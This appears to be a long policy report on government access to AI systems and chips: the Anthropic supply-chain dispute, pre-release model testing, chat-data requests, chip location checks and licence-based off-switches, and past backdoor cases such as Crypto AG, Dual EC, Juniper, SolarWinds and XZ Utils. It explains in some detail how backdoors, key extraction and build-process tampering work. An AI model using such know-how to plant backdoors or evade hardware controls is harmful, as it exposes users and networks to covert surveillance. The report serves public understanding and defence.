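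On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

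The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until it acts, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, while the California ruling blocks the wider government ban.

### Access to models before release

Developers have been much more willing to let governments test their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and cannot compel developers to take part. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute runs similar tests.

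Developers often supply these testers with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If a model refuses every question about making a pathogen, the tester learns little about its knowledge of the subject or what it might reveal to someone who got past the refusals. But a model without safeguards is also more useful to anyone who wants to attack computer systems, so it matters who receives it and where it runs. Someone who holds the weights on a government network can copy the model, while a tester who sends prompts to the developer's servers can study its behaviour but cannot simply copy it.

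Testing can also give a government early knowledge of serious flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI told OpenAI, which said it fixed them within one business day. An intelligence agency that found the same flaws might have been tempted to keep them secret.

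The NSA belongs to an interagency task force, set up in 2024 under the institute's leadership, that tests AI for national security risks. It also takes part in a voluntary federal review under which the government can examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. The agency has expertise in judging whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, but it also exploits such flaws as part of its own work. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, it began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. The NSA can therefore be a model's evaluator, its customer, and a potential beneficiary of its weaknesses.

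Pre-release review gives the government access to a model openly and with the developer's consent. Nobody has shown that the government has used this access to plant anything. But the arrangement may become less voluntary. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage policy for almost a year before treating the same restrictions as a threat, and other developers have probably noticed the consequences of refusing.

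### Requests for users' chats

Police treat chatbot conversations much like emails or search histories. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of child-abuse websites, who had described some of his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. They asked OpenAI for the records of whoever had typed those prompts. The investigators were using the prompts to look for an unknown user, rather than requesting a named suspect's account.

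OpenAI publishes counts of government requests every six months. For the second half of 2024, it reported 71 requests, in response to which it disclosed information from 132 accounts. These numbers were tiny compared with ChatGPT's user base, which was about 300 million a week at the end of that period, though they have presumably grown since. Anthropic also publishes counts. Such reports are useful for tracking ordinary criminal requests but reveal little about national security demands, which US law lets companies disclose only in broad numerical ranges.

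The data investigators can get depends on what the developer has kept. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because the New York Times wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. While it lasted, OpenAI held conversations that users believed they had deleted, and investigators could in principle have obtained them with a search warrant.

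Governments may also want developers to volunteer information. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company, which then said it would refer more cases. This kind of demand for data depends on the developer monitoring its users and deciding whom to report.

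### Has any government ordered a hidden access path?

No public evidence shows that a government has ordered an AI developer to install a hidden access path. Apart from the NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause cryptography research, the known demands concern the matters described here. In the Anthropic dispute, the only official allegation of a back door was against Anthropic itself, and the government dropped it.

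This absence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the demands that become public are not a fair sample. The Anthropic dispute became public because the company refused and both sides argued in the press, and Apple's British notice did because someone leaked it. An order that a developer quietly obeyed might leave no trace. The people who knew about it could be breaking the law by revealing it, and the company's transparency report would probably not show it, since these reports count requests for users' data, not orders to change a product.

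The lack of leaks is stronger evidence against some kinds of secret order than others. Secretly changing how a leading model is trained would probably involve a fair number of engineers, any of whom might object, resign or talk to a reporter, so the lack of a leak is some evidence that it hasn't happened. Copying stored chats might take only a lawyer and an administrator. If the order went to the developer's cloud company, the developer's staff might not know about it.

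## Are location checks and off-switches in AI chips access paths?

Location checks and off-switches in AI chips are a kind of state access that is being debated openly. The United States restricts exports of the best accelerators to China, and smugglers evade the rules by buying chips in countries such as Malaysia and sending them on to China. Congress may soon require a way to tell where exported chips are. Some researchers and legislators want to go further and let an authority disable a chip.

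### How a location check works

The leading method estimates distance from the time a chip takes to answer a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
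3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into a distance. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the area.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. For a chip meant to stay in Malaysia and a server in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out China. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away, and a reply through fibre from there would take at least 19 milliseconds.

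Replies take longer than the distance alone requires, because cables take detours, routers hold traffic in queues and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is. A dishonest operator can add delay too, but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near the landmark, while a slow one does not show that it has left the country. The method is more precise when landmarks are nearby. In that paper's measurements, it located a recent Nvidia chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but an older one only to within 298 km.

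Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers might use fast private cables to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could work against a system calibrated on ordinary internet traffic, but not against one that relies only on the speed of light. A cautious checker should use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route is a radio link. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

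Copying the key is a more serious attack. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the challenges while the chip runs in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. An attacker who controls a landmark server could also report false times.

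Even an accurate location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The check also fails while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be powered and connected to reply.

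The method is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Physical inspections cost more, and inspectors can be deceived. In a 2026 case involving the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. *Export Controls*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends timing checks supplemented by a few inspections.

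### Nvidia's software version

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs an agent, a small program that sends readings such as temperature and power use to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent cannot change a GPU's settings. TechInformed relays a Reuters report that the software would estimate location partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

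The agent's code is open source, so a customer can see what it collects. On the newest chips, it also supports attestation. The GPU signs measurements of its configuration, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The customer still has to trust Nvidia's chip, certificates and attestation result.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said the software, until then optional, would be mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, it will verify chips' locations for US Commerce Department audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence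 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would determine locations for those audits.

### Off-switches that run on licences

Sending an "off" signal to a smuggled chip would be unreliable, because its new owner could disconnect it from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops by default and needs regular permission to continue. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would work like this:

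1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data.

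An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100.

Whoever holds the private key decides which chips run. Petrie leaves open who that should be, but mentions domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement as possibilities. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could replace the matching public key on chips already sold, because it is part of the circuit. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

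Requiring more signatures on a licence makes it harder for a thief to issue one but easier for a government to block one. Suppose five organisations hold keys and a licence needs four of them to sign. A thief has to steal four keys, but a government that can stop two holders from signing can switch off every chip. If a licence needs only two signatures, the government has to stop four holders, but the thief needs just two keys. Spreading the holders across rival countries makes it harder for any one state to compel enough of them, but a political quarrel could then interrupt the supply of licences.

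Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop work immediately. But a chip's remaining allowance resets to zero whenever it loses power, so a cluster would need new licences before it could restart after a power cut.

Chipmakers can already sign firmware that disables chips they have sold, but someone has to install it, and the owner can refuse. Under a licence system, an owner who does nothing loses the use of the chip. The state would only have to order the key holder to stop signing licences. It would not need to make the holder write or sign anything, and whether it could compel a company to do that was the hard legal question in the FBI's dispute with Apple.

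### Flexible hardware guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious device that would let an AI developer prove claims about its work without revealing the work. For example, a developer could show that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. A "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and check that it follows the agreed rules. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that either reveals tampering or responds to it by permanently disabling the accelerator.

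This device needs far more access than a location check does. It has to read data about the accelerator's workload, and it can enforce rules about future use only if it can also block that use. Petrie and Aarne's design goals therefore include open-source components, no hidden surveillance or control, and a way for third parties to verify that the system works as described. They acknowledge that building the device deeply into a chip would make it harder to remove but also harder to audit.

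The rules could change only if enough parties named in advance approved an update. The design also allows updates that change the rules for accepting later updates. Parties that controlled one such vote could give themselves lasting control, so the list of approvers matters as much as the cryptography. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in devices would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts serious work.

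### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was planning a bill to track chips and possibly stop them from starting up in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month with Foster among its sponsors, deals only with finding diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

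The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department would choose the mechanism and could accept periodic on-site audits instead of a timing check. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

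The Commerce Department could not use the Chip Security Act to demand an off-switch, but the Act does not stop a chipmaker from adding one or a later law from requiring one. Under its text, the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes this clause in *The Chip Security Act* and says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which is a stronger claim than the clause supports.

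The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds suggests that some form of tracking is feasible.

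On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the Act needed from senior legislators to be added to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act had changed little in the negotiations, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Export rules already encourage tracking. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an authorisation that foreign buyers can use only if they can verify that chips have stayed in the approved country, and timing checks are one accepted way to do so.

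### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

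Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, addressed both Washington and Beijing, writing that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, only dangerous vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated. He wrote that building a kill switch into a chip would invite attacks by hackers and hostile states. Reber considered software such as a phone's "find my phone" feature different because it is optional and the user controls it.

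A social media account linked to Chinese state television then called the H20 unsafe, and news reports said officials were urging companies not to buy it. By late August, Nvidia had reportedly told suppliers to pause work on the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

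China published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) asked how a remote shutdown would work, since a GPU sits inside a server and does not handle its own internet connection. A licence system would avoid that problem, but buyers would notice a chip that regularly needed permission to run. A dormant trigger hidden in the circuits or firmware is harder to rule out. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, because it wanted its companies to use domestic chips.

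The suspicion had some basis, though. American legislators were publicly proposing to track and disable chips, and that August Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought smugglers might divert. Those trackers were in the packaging or the servers, so they are not evidence about the H20 itself, but they do show that the US government was willing to track AI hardware without telling the buyer.

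### Does disclosure settle the matter?

As supporters of location checks argue, a narrow function that the maker discloses and outsiders can audit is not a backdoor, because a backdoor is by definition hidden. A timing check is an access path only in a weak sense, because it reads one fact about the chip and cannot reach the model or stop the chip's work. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security (The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*).

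An off-switch is an access path even if its maker describes it openly. A cloud company that knows all about the switch can still lose the use of its cluster if the key holder refuses a licence or is hacked. Nvidia's objection is persuasive here, because outsiders have taken over wiretapping functions that phone companies built for the police, and the keys to a large share of the world's AI computing would be a much more valuable target. The objection is weaker against a timing check. Any code that handles messages from a network can contain a vulnerability, but a timing check only has to sign a short number, so its code can be small and easy to inspect.

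Critics also fear that a modest requirement will grow, and they have some evidence. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for timing checks, said regulators might later lock down or throttle chips in restricted places. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for some customers in about a year. Foster now plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Even so, a location check does not contain a dormant off-switch. Adding an off-switch would require a new law and a change to the firmware or the chip, and opponents could object at either step.

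| Design | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can do | Can the owner refuse? | What can others audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Rough location | Nothing to the chip's work | Depends on export rules | The method; the firmware only if the maker opens it |
| Fleet Intelligence | Inventory, condition and location | Nothing, if the agent is read-only as Nvidia says | Yes, except neoclouds outside the US once the new rule applies | The agent's code, but not Nvidia's service |
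| Licence-based off-switch | That the chip is asking for a licence | Stop the chip by withholding licences | No, once it is in the chip | The design, plus a sample of chips taken apart |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | Whether the chip kept to agreed rules | Change the rules or block use, with enough approvals | No, once the chip depends on it | Everything, if the makers meet their goals |

The danger depends most on whether the mechanism can control the chip or only report from it. If it only sends information out, someone with a leaked key or a secret order can expose or falsify the chip's location but cannot halt a training run. Independent audit is the next most important factor, because without it the owner has to trust the maker's claim that a location check does nothing else. Publishing the agent's source code is not enough if the firmware underneath stays closed.

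The owner's consent is harder to insist on, because a location check that any owner could switch off would catch few smugglers. A state can reasonably make tracking a condition of export, provided it says so before the sale and the buyer is free to choose another supplier. Buyers of the most advanced accelerators may have little choice of supplier.

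## How have states got into commercial systems before?

Governments are publicly debating AI chip tracking, but hardly anyone outside the agencies involved knew about the best-documented cases of state access while they were happening. Intelligence services have secretly owned a supplier, weakened a technical standard, altered equipment in transit and hidden code in software updates. Intruders have also broken into wiretapping systems that phone companies maintained for the police.

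| Case | Route | Time in place | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Secret ownership of a supplier | 1970–2018 | CIA and West German intelligence; documented |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Weakened standard | 2006–2014 | NSA; strong evidence, no admission |
| Juniper ScreenOS | Altered source code | 2012–2015 | Reportedly hackers linked to China |
| Interdiction | Equipment altered in transit | Under way by 2010 | NSA; its own document |
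| SolarWinds | Compromised update | 2019–2020 | Russian foreign intelligence, according to the US government |
| XZ Utils | Compromised maintainer | Early 2024, after two years of preparation | Unknown |
| Athens | Wiretapping function in phone switches | 2004–2005 | Unproven; Greece sought an alleged CIA officer |
| Salt Typhoon | Carrier networks, including wiretap systems | From 2021 or earlier | China, according to the US and its allies |

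### Crypto AG and secret ownership

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, whose diplomats, soldiers and spies used them to protect their messages. According to Crypto Museum, which advised reporters on the technical side of the story, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of the company from 12 June 1970. They paid about $5.75 million and used a Liechtenstein law firm to hide their names. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994 and sold off the company's assets in 2018.

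The founder, Boris Hagelin, had been helping the Americans since 1951, when he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The arrangement went further when the company needed outside help to move from gears to electronic circuits. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, explains that the NSA designed the inner workings of the first fully electronic model, released in 1967. The machine's endless stream of characters looked random but repeated itself soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The agency still had to intercept the messages, but the rigged design could then cut the time needed to break the code from months to seconds. Crypto AG made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everybody else.

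At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto AG machines. The CIA's historians judged that 80 to 90% of Iran's communications were readable. The Soviet Union and China, the main US adversaries, never bought the machines because they suspected the company's Western ties.

The company's own engineers were the hardest people to fool. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. Mengia Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that it worried the NSA. The factory had put it into 50 machines before executives noticed, and they sold those machines to banks. The agencies eventually required bugdoors, meaning rigged algorithms that passed the usual statistical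 tests and whose weakness, if anyone found it, could easily be blamed on a programming or human error.

After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina thought its Crypto AG cipher machines had exposed its messages. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician working secretly for the CIA and BND, who persuaded the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing of the scheme, and held him for nine months. After publicity about the case, at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

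The full story came out in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on a 96-page CIA history and a German oral history. The evidence is very strong for a covert operation. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine, and Bernd Schmidbauer, a former German chancellery minister, confirmed the operation in full, according to Swissinfo. In November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. The Swiss government learned of it only in late 2019, according to SecurityWeek.

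### Dual_EC_DRBG, a weakened standard

An agency that weakens a standard can compromise products from many companies without owning any of the companies. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence of numbers for encryption keys and other uses. It keeps a secret internal state, and anyone who learns that state can calculate every number that follows, including those used for keys.

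Dual EC uses two fixed, public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but working out the secret number from the result is, as far as anyone knows publicly, infeasible. The generator works like this:

1. It multiplies P by the current state and takes the horizontal (x) coordinate of the result as its new state, s₁.
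2. It multiplies Q by s₁ and takes the x-coordinate of that point. It drops the top 16 of the 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
3. For the next output, it multiplies P by s₁ to get the state s₂, and repeats.

Suppose that somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ, and sees one full output. The 16 missing bits have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, and a computer can try them all. The right value gives the x-coordinate of the point s₁Q, and the curve's equation then gives the point itself, apart from a sign that makes no difference. The attacker multiplies the point by d:

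d × (s₁Q) = s₁ × (dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. The attacker can check the 65,536 guesses against a little more output to find the right one, and then predict all the generator's later output.

Whoever chose P and Q could easily have known d by picking a secret number first and using it to calculate one point from the other. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST, the US standards agency, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who was working on the standard, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. A different way of generating Q would have made d much harder for the designers to know, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and that he could not discuss it publicly.

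The NSA's design went into an international standard in 2005 and a NIST standard in June 2006. In the first NIST version, a product that mixed fresh input into the state could often defeat the attack by accident. A March 2007 revision added a step that made the attack work again. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler, faster change would have done that without repairing the backdoor.

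That August two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed how a backdoor in Dual EC could work. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. It let users generate their own points but advised against it, and its certification rules required the points supplied in the standard. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its encryption library.

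Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers tested the attack in 2014 on software that protects web connections. They did not have the NSA's d, so they replaced the official points with a pair whose d they knew. Against one version of RSA's library, a cluster of 16 processors recovered the generator's state and broke the connection in under three seconds. The attack on another version took up to 64 minutes.

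In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST removed the algorithm the following April. The NSA has never admitted that it kept d, and nobody has published the value. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the NSA's paying RSA to make it a default. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, called the failure to drop support for the algorithm "regrettable" in an article quoted in Threatpost's *NSA Official*. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* records that Le Monde treated the article as an admission of a backdoor, though Wertheimer did not go that far. The memos, the payment and the blocked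 alternative still make an innocent explanation very unlikely.

### How an intruder took over Juniper's version

Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, in October 2008. The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic as it crosses the internet. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected backdoor (*Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers*, 2021). In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper said only that it had followed a NIST standard, as other large companies had (Juniper Networks, 2020).

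Juniper used its own Q and planned to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found that the second generator never ran because two routines shared a loop counter, and one set it to its final value before the other could start its loop. The device therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The attack needs about 26 bytes, and the same release lengthened a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection from 20 bytes to 32.

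Anyone who knew the secret value d for Juniper's point Q could therefore have read VPN traffic as early as 2008. It is not known whether anyone did, because Juniper has never explained how it generated Q.

In 2012 an intruder changed Q in Juniper's source code, along with a test value that would have revealed the change. From then on, whoever knew the d for the new Q could read the traffic. The intruder only had to record the traffic, which would leave no trace on the firewall. To confirm that this was practical, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q, and decrypted individual connections from the recorded packets alone.

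Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code during an internal review. Its first patch restored the original Q and left Dual EC in place. Juniper removed Dual EC only after outside researchers published their analysis.

Bloomberg reported that hackers from APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, were responsible, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper discovered in 2012 that hackers had stolen the ScreenOS source code, but did not notice when they returned and altered it on the server where the company prepared new releases. Bloomberg's sources date a second backdoor, a hidden master password, to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013, which is better evidence because it comes from the software itself. The case against China is weaker than the technical findings because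 it relies on anonymous sources and a document that Juniper has not published. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

### Equipment altered in transit

Some operations need no help from the manufacturer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published part of an internal NSA article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). It describes how NSA staff redirected shipments of servers, routers and other network devices to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", then repacked the devices and sent them on to the customer. A beacon later contacts the NSA over the customer's network, and the agency can use that connection to get further into the network. The article calls these operations some of the most productive carried out by the NSA's hacking unit.

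Der Spiegel published a fuller version in January 2015. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes that version's account of devices bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. The NSA knew the devices would join the country's internet backbone, but learned only after the beacon called back that the mobile phone network used the same backbone.

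Photographs published with the original article showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company offered to send equipment to decoy addresses. Decoy addresses might defeat someone who looks for a customer's name on a parcel, but not an agency that can read Cisco's order records. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* concluded that the document disclosed no new vulnerability and no details of the implants, so Cisco had nothing to patch.

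The NSA's own description is strong evidence that it altered devices in transit, but gives no indication of how many. US authorities reportedly hid trackers in shipments of AI servers in 2025, which suggests they can still get at hardware in transit, although a tracker is far less intrusive than an implant.

### Updates and maintainers

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders first tested whether they could add code to Orion undetected, then began inserting a backdoor in February 2020. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, initially dated the break-in to September 2019. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* later changed the date to January 2019, based on a statement by the company's chief executive.

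The intruders attacked the build process, in which a company's computers turn source code into a finished program. CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds hired, analyses the tool they used in *SUNSPOT*. When a build of Orion began, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then put the original back afterwards. A programmer who read the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered program with its own key, so the program passed the check meant to catch tampering.

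SolarWinds sent the compromised software to an estimated 18,000 customers, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021). The intruders went further into the networks of only a small share of them, including nine US agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which denied involvement. Several companies independently analysed the code, so the mechanism is not in doubt. The attribution to Russia depends more on intelligence that the US government has not released.

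Somebody using the name Jia Tan became one of the people trusted to publish XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone. In 2021 Jia Tan began sending useful fixes. The next year, other accounts with little history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer.

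In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of the XZ library with a backdoor hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked it was in the release package but not in the public source repository, where reviewers would normally look. On Linux systems where the remote login program loads XZ, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands without logging in.

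Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published the finding on 29 March 2024, when the new version had reached mainly test editions of Linux. Without that discovery, the new version might have reached a large share of the world's servers within a few months, including those in AI clusters.

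Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, although anyone can inspect the XZ code. The patience and skill involved make it plausible that a state was responsible. Jia Tan's working hours are poor evidence of identity, because anyone can set a computer's clock to another time zone.

### Access built for the police

Phone networks contain lawful interception functions, which let a carrier copy a customer's calls for an authorised agency. In 2004 intruders used one against the Greek government. Vodafone Greece's switches, made by Ericsson, included the interception software, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system for ordering wiretaps and keeping a record of them. Around the time of the Athens Olympics that August, the intruders installed hidden code that turned the function on and sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid phones. They listened to about 100 people, including the prime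 minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several ministers.

The operation lasted until March 2005. That January, the intruders had updated their code, which stopped some text messages from being delivered, and Ericsson found the code while investigating the fault. Vodafone removed it at once, which warned the eavesdroppers, and they switched off their phones before the authorities could trace them. The Greek government told the public in February 2006. The technical evidence of the intrusion is strong, but it is much less certain who was responsible. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, an alleged CIA officer who had worked at the US embassy, but no court has tested the accusation.

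A 1994 US law requires carriers to be able to conduct wiretaps. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed in November that the hackers had copied some information about those orders, stolen call records, and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. Chinese intelligence could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had identified.

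Agencies from 13 countries published a much fuller account in August 2025. They dated the activity to at least 2021 and linked it to three Chinese companies that supply China's military and security services. The intruders mostly got in through known router flaws that already had patches, then changed the routers' settings to keep their access and copy traffic. The FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries. China denies involvement.

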